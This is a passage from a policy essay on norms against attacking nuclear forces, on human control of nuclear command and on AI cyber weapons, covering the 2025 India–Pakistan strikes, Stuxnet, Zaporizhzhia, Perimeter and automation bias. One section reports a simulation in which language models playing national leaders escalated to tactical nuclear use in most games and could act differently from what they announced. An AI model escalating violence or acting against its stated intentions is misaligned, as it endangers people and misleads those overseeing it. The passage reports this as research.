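The most sensitive target was Nur Khan, an air base near the capital. The Strategic Plans Division, which does Pakistan's nuclear planning, has offices more than a kilometre away in the same military cantonment. A Pakistani official said the strike had damaged two roofs and a hangar, while an Indian officer said it had hit an operations command centre. Pakistan's foreign minister told Reuters that the attack "left us with no option but to retaliate". The timing makes this doubtful, because Indian officials say Pakistani missiles began arriving after 1:40 a.m. Indian time, more than an hour before the strike on Nur Khan.

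In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, makes a stronger claim about India's conduct. He warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting plans could attack infrastructure related to nuclear weapons and provoke nuclear retaliation. He then writes, without giving a source, that India "launched such an attack" in 2025.

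Other accounts support parts of this. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, states that India attacked air and missile bases "likely to have nuclear-related roles". India also used Harpy and Harop drones, Israeli weapons that circle over an area and then dive on a target. A Harpy can home in on a radar's signal with no operator, so it is autonomous in a limited sense. But the Stimson Center describes India using these drones against air-defence radars on 8 May. On the last night India launched them alongside cruise missiles and rockets, but the cratered runways and broken hangars look more like damage from missiles, which carry larger warheads. Kimball's own earlier article with Liang, *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (2025), mentions only "missiles and drones" at the air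 bases.

India struck bases that probably had nuclear roles, and it used autonomous weapons in the same campaign. The evidence does not establish that those weapons hit the bases, let alone that AI planned the attack. Weapons have been able to home in on radar signals for decades.

According to a separate rumour, India had bombed an alleged nuclear weapons store in the Kirana Hills. The Stimson Center found minimal evidence for this, mostly false reports of radiation leaks and videos of unknown origin, at least one of them from another conflict. India's air force denied the strike. The aviation historian Tom Cooper still insisted in 2026 that it had happened, citing videos and other signs (Sharma, 2026). Unless better evidence appears, the denial is more credible. The rumour was dangerous even if it was false, because officials in a crisis might have believed it. In ThePrint's *Strikes on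 nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis* (2025), SIPRI blames the danger partly on disinformation and partly on the strikes themselves.

India and Pakistan accepted a ceasefire on 10 May. American officials had helped to arrange it, though India maintains that the talks were bilateral. The New York Times reported that Washington was particularly alarmed by India's strike on Nur Khan, the base closest to Pakistan's nuclear planners. The Stimson Center prefers a CNN chronology in which "alarming intelligence" reached American officials before that strike. It suggests that the officials may have seen Pakistan preparing missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear forces. If so, the nuclear risk was already rising before India hit the base.

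### Sabotage by computer code

Cyber attacks on nuclear programmes are harder to document. The best-known is Stuxnet, malicious code discovered in 2010. It altered the speed of centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz while showing the operators normal readings, and it probably wrecked about a thousand machines. Iran replaced them and continued enriching. Journalists and researchers attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it. Many lawyers would treat code that destroys machinery as a use of force under the UN Charter, as they would a bomb.

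In 2017 the New York Times reported that in 2014 President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme. Several North Korean tests failed in the following years, but new missiles often fail anyway, and outsiders cannot tell which failures the operations caused.

Nuclear-armed states also spy on one another's nuclear institutions. In 2020 hackers whom the US government linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service got into networks at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads. The Energy Department said they had reached only business systems.

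Stuxnet and the reported operations against North Korea aimed to slow weapons programmes that the attackers considered illegitimate. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's condition about NPT compliance seems not to rule out such operations. Neither involved cutting a government off from its nuclear weapons during a crisis, so they provide little evidence of whether states would leave a rival's command system alone.

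### Civil nuclear facilities

India and Pakistan signed an agreement on 31 December 1988 not to damage each other's nuclear installations or help anyone else to do so. The agreement covers reactors, fuel plants, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and other sites that hold nuclear material or significant amounts of radioactive material. Every 1 January the two governments exchange lists of these sites with their coordinates. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) announced the latest exchange less than eight months after the fighting. It was the 35th in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026).

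This record is impressive for two governments that have suspended most other cooperation. It is weaker evidence that the agreement prevents attacks, because neither side would gain much from spreading radioactive material near its own border and both might have spared these sites anyway. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's overview, *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, notes that the agreement has no compliance measures, that its definition of a facility is unclear and that each side has questioned whether the other's list is complete.

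The definition matters to the Kirana Hills rumour because the agreement covers installations with nuclear materials "in any form", which could include a store of warheads. But the pledge protects listed facilities, and Pakistan is unlikely to send India the coordinates of a secret weapons store. An air base with no nuclear material falls outside the agreement, so the strike on Nur Khan did not obviously breach it.

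Article 56 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if the attack could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. A power station loses this protection only if it gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. The article does not mention enrichment plants or research reactors, and it binds only states that have joined the protocol.

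Russia and Ukraine have both joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 56 of the protocol forbids attacking a nuclear power plant but not occupying one. Russian troops nevertheless fired on the Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe, when they captured it in March 2022, and a building near the reactors caught fire. Fighting has since repeatedly cut the plant's outside power, which it needs to cool its fuel even when the reactors are shut down. One outage in the autumn of 2025 lasted about a month. Drones struck the site in April 2024, and each government blamed the other. In February 2025 a drone tore a hole in the steel shelter over the destroyed reactor at Chernobyl. Ukraine accused Russia, which denied responsibility.

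The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) responded by stationing experts at Ukraine's plants. In 2023 its director general, Rafael Grossi, asked both sides to observe five principles at Zaporizhzhia, including no attacks from or against the plant. The denials suggest that both governments at least recognise a norm against attacking nuclear plants, since neither has claimed a right to bomb a reactor. They also make the norm hard to enforce, because neither government accepts blame for any particular drone attack.

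Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear facilities openly. Israel began bombing them on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States struck enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout the fighting and then, after giving warning, at an American base in Qatar. It later suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which left inspectors knowing less about its nuclear material than before the bombing.

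Article 56 did not apply, because it does not mention enrichment plants and none of the three states has ratified the protocol. The UN Charter's general ban on force applied, though Israel and the United States claimed self-defence. IAEA member states had declared in the 1980s that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violated the Charter. In September 2025, after the bombing, Iran withdrew a new draft resolution against such attacks, citing American pressure.

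Israel and the United States spared Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station, in June 2025. Grossi had warned that a direct hit there could release large amounts of radioactivity. Neither attacker had accepted the treaty rule, so fear of contamination probably did more than law to protect the reactor. If so, the norm offers little protection to civil facilities that an attacker thinks it can destroy without contaminating a wide area.

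### Reading the lack of nuclear escalation

Russia and Pakistan both suffered attacks on forces or bases with nuclear roles and did not use nuclear weapons. This disproves the simplest warning, that any such attack will bring nuclear retaliation, but it is much weaker evidence about the size of the risk. If the attacks on the radars, the bombers and the Pakistani bases had each carried a 10% chance of nuclear use, the chance that none of the three would lead to it would still have been 0.9³, or about 73%.

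The attacks also did limited damage. None came close to removing the target's ability to retaliate, and Russia's attackers had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. A government that loses a few bombers can safely wait before responding. These cases provide no evidence about what a government would do if it were losing contact with all its forces, when it might not think waiting was safe.

People may be more frightened during a crisis than its peaceful ending suggests. Christopher Clary, a political scientist at the University at Albany, told Reuters that Pakistan may have seen the Nur Khan strike as more dangerous than India intended. According to the Stimson Center, Indian media reported that intercepted communications showed Pakistani worries about further attacks on command and control.

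*Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), by the British think tank BASIC, explains why the crisis subsided by drawing on earlier research, which emphasises a shared fear of nuclear war and each side's confidence that the other will not force it to choose between humiliating defeat and nuclear escalation. That confidence can erode. After the ceasefire, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that "nuclear blackmail" would not deter India from striking again. According to War on the Rocks, some former Indian officers see value in showing that Pakistan cannot protect its arsenal. If officials conclude from 2025 that such strikes are safe, the next ones may go further.

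This record shows some signs of a norm. The United States objected when Ukraine, which it was arming, hit Russian radars, and India denied bombing a nuclear store when it could have boasted of it. But simple caution could also explain both reactions. None of the attackers appears to have considered a target off limits just because it had a nuclear role.

### A wargame about nuclear command

Nobody has publicly documented a cyber attack that cut a nuclear-armed government off from its weapons. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame that studied how people might behave if they could carry one out. The 580 players were divided into 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up a revolt in a border region and moved in security forces.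 In the second, it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had an "exploit", a cyber weapon that would probably block the neighbour's nuclear launches for an unknown length of time. Some learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. Others were in both of these positions, or neither.

| Result | Exploit only | Exploit and vulnerability | Vulnerability only | Neither |
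|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the exploit, first scenario | 45% | About half the exploit-only rate | Had none | Had none |
| Used the exploit, second scenario | 82% | 92% | Had none | Had none |
| Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, just over 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Players often described the exploit as covert and less escalatory than other options. But teams that had one were more likely to put nuclear forces on alert, and many combined it with air strikes or other attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of the 43 teams whose second-scenario plans discussed attacking those forces, only four would have attacked them without a cyber attack on nuclear command.

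Contrary to the usual case for the non-interference norm, none of the teams with only the vulnerability fired early. Many of their players said the vulnerability made them more cautious because they were unsure their own weapons would work. However, many vulnerable teams gave launch authority to lower commanders or automated the launch decision. One told local commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell the neighbour about this order. The game therefore supports the worry about delegation and automation much more than the worry about firing early.

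The game also suggests that the norm would be hard to agree on. Schneider and colleagues draw that conclusion because even teams that were vulnerable to the same weapon wanted to use it. But the scenario didn't mention any promise between the two states to leave each other's command systems alone, so the game measured how tempting the attack was without a norm. A promise might have changed some teams' minds.

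Other features of the design limit how far the results apply to real governments. The players faced no opponent who reacted, so no team learned that its exploit had failed or that the neighbour had retaliated. The researchers deliberately made the cyber weapon more effective than a real one would probably be. Most players were American, and only 16% claimed nuclear expertise. The nuclear-use figures are also based on few decisions. With 115 teams spread over four conditions, 21% is about six teams and 11% is about three. The exploit-use figures are more reliable, because most teams that had an exploit used it in the second scenario.

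Players tended to trust the weapon and play down the weakness, even though the two were described in almost the same way. Real officials may be more sceptical of the weapon, particularly if they know how often cyber operations fail. Schneider and colleagues recommend encouraging that scepticism by spreading nuclear communications across more hubs and routes, so that an attacker cannot count on one break-in to stop a launch. A government could do this without an agreement with its rivals.

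## A norm of human control over nuclear weapons

In Schneider and colleagues' wargame, many teams that feared a cyber attack on their command system delegated the launch decision to junior commanders or to a machine. Most nuclear-armed states have publicly said that people will stay in control. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists such statements by the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Their wording differs, so a system forbidden under one government's promise may be allowed under another's.

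### The official wordings

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is one of the narrowest promises of its kind because it covers only the decision itself. Software could still interpret warnings of an attack, draw up the options and transmit the order, as long as a person made the choice.

France, Britain and the United States had gone further in their working paper of August 2022, which promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. "Informing" covers the warnings and advice that reach a leader, and "executing" covers everything after the leader decides. At a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, governments endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that described this control in almost the same words and called it "especially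 crucial". Pakistan and the three Western nuclear powers endorsed it, but China did not.

In section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, the US Congress made it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's nuclear orders. The policy covers what happens after a presidential decision, but not the analysis that leads to one. It also applies only to AI, so it would not cover a launch system that ran on hand-written if-then rules.

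The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has the widest wording. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, whether or not those systems contain AI. General Assembly resolutions on disarmament do not bind states, even when they are worded as demands.

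| Text | What people must control | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| US-UK-French paper, August 2022 | Every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear use | Control and be involved |
| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | The same | The same |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Control |
| Section 1638, defence act for 2025 | Carrying out the president's decisions | Take "positive" actions |
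| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" | Control, and take ultimate responsibility |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | The whole command, control and communications system | Control and oversee |
| US national report, May 2026 | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Be "in the loop" in all cases |
| Russian national report, 2026 | "The field of nuclear weapons" | Play a decisive role, under strict oversight by the top leadership |
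| French national report, 2026 | Refers back to the 2022 paper | Refers back to the 2022 paper |
| Indian statements, February and October 2026 | Decisions on nuclear weapons | Control and take the decision |

A commitment to human control can cover much of a nuclear system but require little of the people in it. A person "in the loop" must approve an automated action before it begins, whereas the system can act without permission from a person "on the loop", who can only stop it. The word "oversight" in resolution 80/23 could describe either arrangement. If it includes the second, an officer who merely supervised warning software would satisfy the Assembly's demand.

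The American wording has also changed slightly. In 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop "for all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's 2026 report uses the phrase "in all cases" but drops the reference to all critical actions. The Arms Control Association reads it as a reaffirmation of the same policy, and that was probably the intention. Read literally, though, the new wording requires a person somewhere in the process every time, rather than at each critical action as before.

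Neither version defines "critical". A modern radar discards thousands of false signals a minute, too many for an officer to approve one by one, and each discard affects what the president eventually learns. If this filtering were a critical action, the three governments would have been in breach of their promise on the day they made it. The sensible reading is that filtering is not critical, but this leaves each government to decide privately which steps count as filtering and which as judgement.

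China's white paper is hard to classify because the quoted sentence does not mention nuclear weapons. Of the Chinese statements the Arms Control Association lists, only the one made with Biden mentions them. Pakistan supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Russia told the UN in December 2024 that it opposed putting that phrase into international agreements because international law does not clearly define it. Russia's objection is reasonable, but its own phrase, "a decisive role", is no easier to apply.

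Israel and North Korea are missing from the list. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it would struggle to promise to keep them under human control. North Korea passed a law in 2022 under which its forces would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered the command system. This probably refers to orders that officers would carry out, not to a machine, but no other nuclear-armed government has publicly moved as far away from human control.

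### Why no nuclear-armed state voted for resolution 80/23

Mexico introduced the draft in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta co-sponsored the draft. According to the UN's *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, the Mexican delegate stressed that the text had come out of consultations since July, would cost nothing and would create no new mechanism.

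Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents. Six have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

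In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), France explained the Western votes on behalf of itself, Britain and the United States. The three governments objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, then repeated their promise of 2022. The objection is accurate in that the Assembly mentioned benefits only for disarmament, such as better verification, and did not acknowledge that software might make a false alarm easier to recognise.

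That seems a weak reason to vote against the resolution rather than abstain, since the three governments describe its central demand as their own policy. Other parts of the text probably mattered more. The Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control, and to report voluntarily to international forums on how they implement it. It also presented human control as a stopgap until nuclear weapons are totally eliminated. The same French statement rejects several other resolutions because of what they imply about disarmament or deterrence.

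The Assembly adopted a second resolution that day, on military AI in general, by 167 to 5. The United States and Russia voted against that one too, but Britain and France did not. Britain and France therefore seem willing to discuss military AI at the UN, but not their nuclear command systems on the first resolution's terms. The American objection was broader. Klare quotes the US delegation's warning that the general resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over AI, although the United States had voted for a similar text a year earlier.

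Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani summarised the other explanations in a January 2026 piece for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Russia considered it premature for the Assembly to take up the subject before the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves. China only abstained, but its reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan complained that the resolution ignored nuclear risks from AI outside command systems and overlooked how differently states run those systems and how much they disclose. Mennesson and Harjani infer that the opponents did not want even a non-binding text to create expectations about their conduct.

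This is the most convincing explanation because it fits governments that disagree on much else. The vote is therefore poor evidence that anyone plans to automate a launch, since a government that wants to keep a person in charge may still not want 118 other governments to define what that involves.

The Assembly put the same item on its agenda for the session that began in September 2026. *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026) reports that on 19 October the Indian delegate Manish Tewari told the First Committee that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The statement was slightly more supportive than India's abstention a year earlier. An agenda item guarantees a debate but not a new text, and it is unclear whether the committee voted on one.

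States without nuclear weapons have continued to press for human control in other forums. At talks in Geneva in 2026, which mostly concerned conventional forces, numerous participants insisted that humans must make decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). At a conference in early December, the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright, called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

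### Shenzhen, November 2026

Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 for the first three-way summit of the largest nuclear powers. They issued a four-point declaration, which Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces. The first three points concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

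The peace declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin does not mention AI or human control. All three governments published it, and their versions differ mainly in the order of the names (Ozimek, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, 2026). The leaders set no date for the dialogue on nuclear risks. Putin conceded afterwards that the text set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The dialogue could cover automation, but the declaration does not require anyone to raise it.

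AI came up when Trump and Xi met separately. Three accounts of that conversation are public, and they differ in how much they claim:

- Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good.
- Xinhua reported that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control".
- Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told the television channel CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

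Bessent is the only source for the claim about military decisions. Rediff (2026) and *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, both report it, but they quote the same interview and so do not corroborate each other. Xinhua's sentence is compatible with Bessent's account, but it describes what Xi proposed rather than what Trump accepted, and it does not mention the armed forces.

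Even if Bessent's account is accurate, the arrangement he described protects nuclear decisions less than the Biden-Xi statement did. He did not mention nuclear weapons, although using them would presumably count as a major military action. He also spoke of humans being involved in military decisions that "SI makes", using the Trump administration's abbreviation of "superintelligence", its name for AI. Being involved in a machine's decision is a smaller role than making the decision. His wording in an interview is weak evidence of what was agreed, but there is no joint text to consult instead. The 2024 statement therefore remains the clearest American and Chinese commitment on nuclear weapons and AI, and neither government appears to have withdrawn it.

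### Perimeter

The phrase "human in the loop" sounds clear until someone applies it to a real system. Perimeter, which the Soviet Union put into service in 1985, is the best-known example. A Russian commander said in 2011 that it was still on duty. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers, and in their accounts it works roughly as follows:

1. In a crisis, the leadership or the General Staff switches the system on.
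2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as flashes, shock waves and radiation.
3. The system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If they do, it waits.
4. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, a small team of officers in a deep bunker receives the authority to launch.
5. The officers fire command rockets, which fly over the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

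Soviet designers reportedly considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter, and their superiors rejected it. The system as built has a human in the loop, since no missiles launch until the officers act. But the officers know little beyond what the system shows them. If the sensors register a large accident as an attack while communications are down, the officers cannot check with anyone.

Perimeter is hard to reconcile with Russia's promise of strict oversight by its highest political and military leadership, because the system is meant for use when that leadership is dead. Russia's leaders could answer that they exercised oversight when they switched the system on, but they could defend the version without officers in the same way, since a leader would have switched that on too. Britain's sealed letters to its submarine captains raise a similar problem without any software, because the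 prime minister who wrote the letter may have died days before anyone opens it.

None of the official texts specifies when a person must make the decision. Wording that required a person to decide after learning of the attack would permit Perimeter as built and forbid the automatic version.

Perimeter may also make a launch on a false alarm less likely, because a leader who trusts that his forces will retaliate even if he dies can wait when his radars show an attack. But a bunker crew with launch authority is one more place where an accident could happen. The false-alarm argument also supports human control less than it seems to, because a leader would trust a system that waits for officers nearly as much as one that does not.

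### Ranked options and automation bias

Suppose a president has eight minutes to choose among three responses on a screen, which software has ranked and listed with estimated casualties. The president picks the top one. This satisfies every official wording on human control, because a person made the choice. Yet the software's ranking may have largely determined that choice, particularly if "wait for confirmation" was not on the list.

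The reason to worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, compared people doing a simulated flying task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. The computer was reliable but not perfect. People with the computer missed events it failed to point out, and some followed its wrong advice even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it. People without it monitored the instruments better.

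A nuclear warning is a bad place for this habit, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, that the software detects 99% of real attacks, and that it raises a false alarm one day in 10,000. The probability that an alarm is real is then

(0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.0001) ≈ 1%.

The software is right on 9,999 days out of 10,000, but 99% of its alarms are false because real attacks are so rare. In a severe crisis, an attack might be a thousand times more likely, and about 90% of alarms would then be real. An officer has to judge which situation applies, and the software cannot determine that from heat readings.

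American presidents already choose from a menu of prepared strikes that people write and rank, so using a menu is not in itself a loss of human control. The safeguard is that the president can ask the officer who briefs him why an option is missing, and that the officer may have doubts of his own. A language model could also give a fluent answer, but its explanation might not match the process that produced the ranking.

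The British, French and American wording best handles software that ranks a president's options, because ranking them is surely an action critical to informing his decision. But an officer who glances at the list before passing it on would technically be "involved". A stricter rule would require that the leader always see the option of waiting, and that at least one adviser form a view before seeing the software's ranking. A government could adopt both requirements without revealing how its system works.

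### Seconds to object

In a third arrangement, software detects an attack and prepares to transmit a launch order, and the crew has 20 seconds to press a button that stops it. This is a person "on the loop". Unlike a system with a human "in the loop", which does not launch unless a person acts, this one launches if the crew does nothing, even if they are confused, dead or cut off.

The American report of 2026 would forbid this arrangement, since it commits to a human in the loop in all cases. The Biden-Xi statement would also forbid it on any natural reading. Resolution 80/23 is less consistent. A human veto might satisfy its demand for "control and oversight", but in another paragraph the Assembly urges states to affirm that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, which this system clearly does.

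Reversing the button solves only part of the problem. Giving the crew 20 seconds to approve the launch would satisfy every official wording but leave them no time to check anything. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery in the Gulf classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. With very little time to decide, the crew accepted the classification and authorised the shot, which killed both airmen.

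A person's presence reduces the risk of an accidental launch only if that person can catch the software's mistakes. Let *f* be the chance per year that the software wrongly recommends a launch, and *c* the chance that a person catches the mistake. The yearly chance of an accidental launch is then *f*(1 − *c*). If *f* is 1% and the officers catch 90% of mistakes, that chance is 0.1%. If engineers make the software ten times more reliable, but the officers come to trust it so completely that they catch nothing, the chance is still 0.1%, because the gain in reliability only offsets the loss of the officers' judgement. None of the official wordings mentions *c*, which depends on time, training and access to independent evidence.

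### A numerical ceiling on accidental launch

Some researchers would therefore regulate outcomes instead of requiring human involvement. Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan, in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), proposed that nuclear-armed states borrow from the regulation of civil nuclear power, where regulators limit the probability of a serious accident and operators decide how to stay within the limit. Nuclear-armed states could likewise agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch. The limit would apply to any technology, so states would not have to define AI or the loop. An officer who rubber-stamped a system's output would not count as a safeguard, because human review would count only if it caught mistakes.

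The difficulty is showing that a state is below the ceiling. If *n* years pass without an accidental launch, statisticians can find the largest yearly probability *p* that is still reasonably consistent with that record by solving

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The nine nuclear-armed states have together held nuclear weapons for about 500 country-years, and none has launched one by accident. This record rules out, at the usual 95% level, an average probability of accidental launch above roughly 0.6% per country per year. Across nine countries, that probability would still allow an accidental launch about every 20 years. Showing from experience alone that the probability is below one in ten million would take 30 million country-years without an accidental launch.

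Engineers in aviation and nuclear power estimate how often each component fails, then combine the estimates to judge the risk to the whole system. They could do the same for a warning system and check their estimates against the record of false alarms. But the method depends on knowing which failures are independent, and an intruder who falsifies the combined data from two sensors defeats both at once. Unlike a faulty chip, an intruder can also choose the worst moment to cause a failure. And software that learns from data can fail in ways that nobody listed in advance, so engineers may have no failure rate to use for it.

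The word "accidental" also excludes a strike that a president orders because he believes a false warning from software, since that launch is deliberate. An agency that counted only launches without valid orders could report a risk near zero while overlooking the most worrying way a war could start.

A ceiling would be more useful inside a government than between governments. An official who had to estimate *c* in writing would have to test how often crews catch planted errors, and might be alarmed by the result. Rivals could not check the estimate without seeing the design, and technical inspection of launch systems has the same problem. The number is probably best used to support the human-control promise, because each government could use it to find out whether its own officers have any real influence.

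### What automation might gain in a crisis

A promise of human control is worth more if governments keep it despite having a reason to break it. The theory of nuclear threats suggests one such reason. A threat to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Thomas Schelling, the American economist who did most to develop the theory, argued that a leader could instead create a risk of war that he did not fully control. An automated launch system would create such a risk.

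Suppose an opponent would lose *V* by giving way and *L* in a nuclear war, and believes that the threat has a probability *q* of ending in war. The opponent gives way if *qL* > *V*. If a nuclear war would be 100 times as bad as giving way, *q* must exceed 1%, so a leader whose threat seems only 0.5% likely to end in war would fail. If he could raise *q* to 2% by handing the decision to a machine, he would win the dispute, provided the opponent reasoned in this way. If the opponent did not, the leader would have accepted a real risk of war.

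In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz used preregistered survey experiments to test how British members of parliament and two samples of the British public respond to automated nuclear threats. In the scenario, Russia had invaded Estonia and made a nuclear threat. Some participants read that an automated system would carry out the threat, while others read that humans would decide whether to carry it out. Automating the threat could make participants find it more credible and become more willing to back down.

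Using members of parliament makes the result more interesting than an ordinary opinion poll, since some of them may one day advise a prime minister. But they faced no consequences and had to assume that the automated system existed. A real government would have trouble proving that it had installed one and could not switch it off, so its opponent might reasonably suspect a bluff. The experiments therefore show that automation could be tempting as a threat, which is a reason to want a norm against it, but not that the threat would work.

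For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London simulated how AI models would behave if they were given the decision to use nuclear weapons. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 games with 329 turns in total. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, announced what it meant to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

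At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Full-scale strategic attacks occurred, but rarely. No model gave in to its opponent's demands, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. This finding is the most relevant to nuclear command, where deadlines are short.

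The 95% figure is weaker evidence about real wars than it seems. It comes from only 21 games, and a different scenario or different instructions might have produced a different result. The models had no population to protect and had probably been trained on a great deal of fiction and strategic writing in which crises escalate. The figure also isn't comparable with the 21% of human teams that used nuclear weapons in one condition of Schneider and colleagues' wargame, because those teams faced a different crisis and made a single plan in each scenario. AI companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

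The simulations also tested models as leaders, a role that no government has proposed for them. A model that advises a leader is a more realistic danger. If it never recommended backing down, its ranking of options would be distorted even if a person made every decision. Payne's results are a good reason to test models for this bias before any command post uses them, but they are not evidence of how a president would respond to a model's advice.

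### What is known about actual practice

No government is publicly known to have built a system that can launch nuclear weapons without human action. Perimeter came closest, and by most accounts it still relied on human officers. If the norm covers only the final decision, compliance looks good, even among states that voted against resolution 80/23. The promises probably did not cause this. Perimeter's designers kept people in the system decades before anyone made the promises, and leaders have an obvious personal interest in not giving a machine the power to start a nuclear war.

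Much less is known about the steps that inform the decision, where Saltini and colleagues expect most of the AI to be used. American commanders have said they want AI for this work and that people will make the final decision. Russia and China disclose less. The passages the Arms Control Association quotes from the 2026 national reports restate the principle of human control but do not specify any task that software must not perform. The association also found no agreed definitions or limits, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice.

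Outsiders therefore have to rely on what governments say about their own systems, and the same description can cover very different ones. A government would report a human in the loop whether it gave its officers ten minutes, raw sensor data and permission to disagree, or only 20 seconds and a button to press.

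## A norm against turning AI into a cyber weapon

A promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control covers a small number of systems that governments own and guard. The AI models that are best at breaking into computers mostly belong to private companies, and customers use them every day to write and repair software. A norm against turning AI into a cyber weapon therefore has to separate forbidden uses from ordinary ones, and its supporters disagree about which uses to forbid.

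### How AI attack tools could make every state less secure

Rival countries run much of the same software. A government that discovers a flaw in a common operating system can either report it to the developer, which will fix it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it to enter a rival's networks. Keeping it secret leaves the government's own hospitals and power companies exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. Governments face this choice more often when they have an AI model that finds flaws quickly.

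Suppose a government holds *n* secret flaws, and each one has a yearly probability *q* of leaking or of turning up in somebody else's search. If these events are independent, the chance that at least one flaw gets out in a year is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

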